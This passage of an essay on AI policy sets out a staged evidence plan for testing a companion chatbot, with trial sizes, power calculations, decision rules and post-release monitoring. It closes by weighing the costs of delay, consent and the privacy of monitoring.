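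The distinction can't take politics out of the science. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk, and to adopt limits based on thresholds. The essay objects that the order did not respond to new evidence about health. For AI, a similar choice would be whether to treat a chatbot as safe or as unproven when a four-week trial finds no harm, and the trial's data can't settle it.

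The essay quotes the American consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who called risk assessment "massive overcomplication and overabstraction". He warned that endlessly refining estimates could become a permanent reason to delay action on harms already obvious to the people suffering them. A company could misuse long AI trials in this way, by calling for another year of research whenever parents complained about a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

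But Weidinger and colleagues cite Nader's 1985 claim that car safety programmes had saved more than 150,000 American lives. He gave much of the credit to enforced standards, which included regular tests of cars and led to large recalls. His objection therefore applies mainly to studies that don't lead to action. Regulators can meet it by deciding in advance how they will respond to each result, and by acting immediately on dangers that a short test has already shown.

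### An evidence plan for a companion chatbot

Suppose a company wants to sell adults a companion chatbot that remembers details of their lives. Before testing begins, the company publishes a plan and appoints an independent board that can stop the study. The main outcome is the score on a standard loneliness questionnaire after one year. The board also tracks sleep, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and hospital treatment for mental health crises.

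| Stage | Participants | Length | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short test | none | two weeks | no severe failure in 30,000 varied conversations |
| Trial | 1,500 volunteers | four weeks, then two without the chatbot | no harm above the agreed limits |
| Limited release | 8,600 applicants, half with access | one year | no important increase in loneliness |
| General release | all adult customers | ongoing | monitoring finds no new serious harm |

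In the short test, evaluators look for severe failures such as encouraging a delusion or telling users to cut off their friends. They test moderate and extreme levels of friendliness, and use both new and long-established accounts. By the rule of three, 30,000 independent conversations with no failures would put the failure rate below about 1 in 10,000. Someone who had one conversation a day could still have up to a 3.6% chance of encountering a failure within a year. Passing this stage therefore justifies only starting a supervised trial.

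The trial randomly assigns 500 people to the chatbot, 500 to a plainer version without memory or claims of feelings, and 500 to daily word games. Half the people in each group are lonely at the start, because lonely people may be among the heaviest users. Participants decide how long to use the product. If 10% drop out, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations between two groups. The two weeks without access show whether any early changes reverse.

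For the limited release, the company holds a lottery among applicants. Half get the chatbot at once, and the rest wait a year. Researchers compare the two groups as the lottery assigned them, including people who lose interest, because those who keep using the chatbot may differ from those who stop.

The board has decided that an increase in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations would matter. This would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. If 30% of the people who are waiting use a rival companion just as much, the measured difference would shrink to 0.07. Detecting that would take about 3,200 people in each group, or 4,300 if a quarter drop out. The board fixes its decisions before anyone sees the data:

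| 95% interval for the measured increase in loneliness | Decision |
|---|---|
| entirely below 0.07 | allow general release |
| includes 0.07 | keep the limit on users and continue the study |
| entirely above 0.07 | stop new sign-ups and change the product |

If the chatbot has no effect, the study has about an 80% chance of clearing it for general release. The middle row prevents the company from treating an uncertain result as proof of safety.

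The board checks the data every three months. If it stopped the study whenever a difference reached the usual 5% level of significance, four checks would give about a 13% chance of stopping the study even if the product were harmless. Requiring a p-value below about 0.018 at each check would lower that chance to 5%. For mental health crises, the board might accept more false alarms, since pausing new sign-ups does less damage than missing a real danger. It would also review any crisis that the chatbot appeared to encourage, without waiting for a statistically significant difference.

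Even a study of 8,600 people is too small to detect rare outcomes reliably. If three people in 1,000 normally need hospital treatment for a crisis each year, about 13 would do so in a group of 4,300. A chatbot that doubled the risk would raise this to about 26, and the study would have only about an even chance of detecting the increase. Monitoring therefore has to continue after general release. The company could introduce major features to randomly chosen users first, so that researchers always have a comparison group.

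Participants keep the same version of the chatbot for the whole year, apart from urgent safety fixes. When the company updates the product for other people, it repeats the short tests. If the rate of any listed failure more than doubles, the new version goes through another four-week trial. The researchers also check whether signs in the first week predict loneliness a year later, which would provide one of the missing pairs of studies.

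### Who pays for delay and who carries the risk

The plan takes almost 14 months, and some people would lose out by waiting. Li, Jiang and Liu cite research in which people felt less lonely immediately after using an AI companion. If a million people wanted this chatbot and it helped them, nearly all of them would have gone without it for a year. But if it seriously harmed 0.5% of users, an immediate release would seriously harm 5,000 people, compared with about 20 in the limited release.

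If one company delayed its companion chatbot for a long study, some people would use a rival product instead, which might increase their risk if the rival had done less testing. Competitors would also gain customers during the delay, which gives every company a reason to skip the study. A rule for all companion chatbots would deal with both problems better than a voluntary plan.

People in a trial have agreed to take a risk, and someone is watching for harm, but customers in a gradual release may not know that the company is learning from their experience. The heaviest users are likely to be harmed first, possibly long before there are enough cases for anyone to notice. Customers should at least know what the company has not yet tested, and have a way to report a harmful pattern without having to point to one specific bad reply.

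Monitoring creates a privacy risk because it can require a company to store and analyse people's most private conversations. Li, Jiang and Liu warn against using safety to justify unlimited surveillance, and recommend consent, limited data collection and short retention periods. Anderson and colleagues also favour follow-ups that users choose to join. But people who talk to a chatbot all night may be the least willing to let researchers read what they write. A short questionnaire every three months, without access to conversations, would reveal less about what the chatbot did but might keep more of these people in the study.
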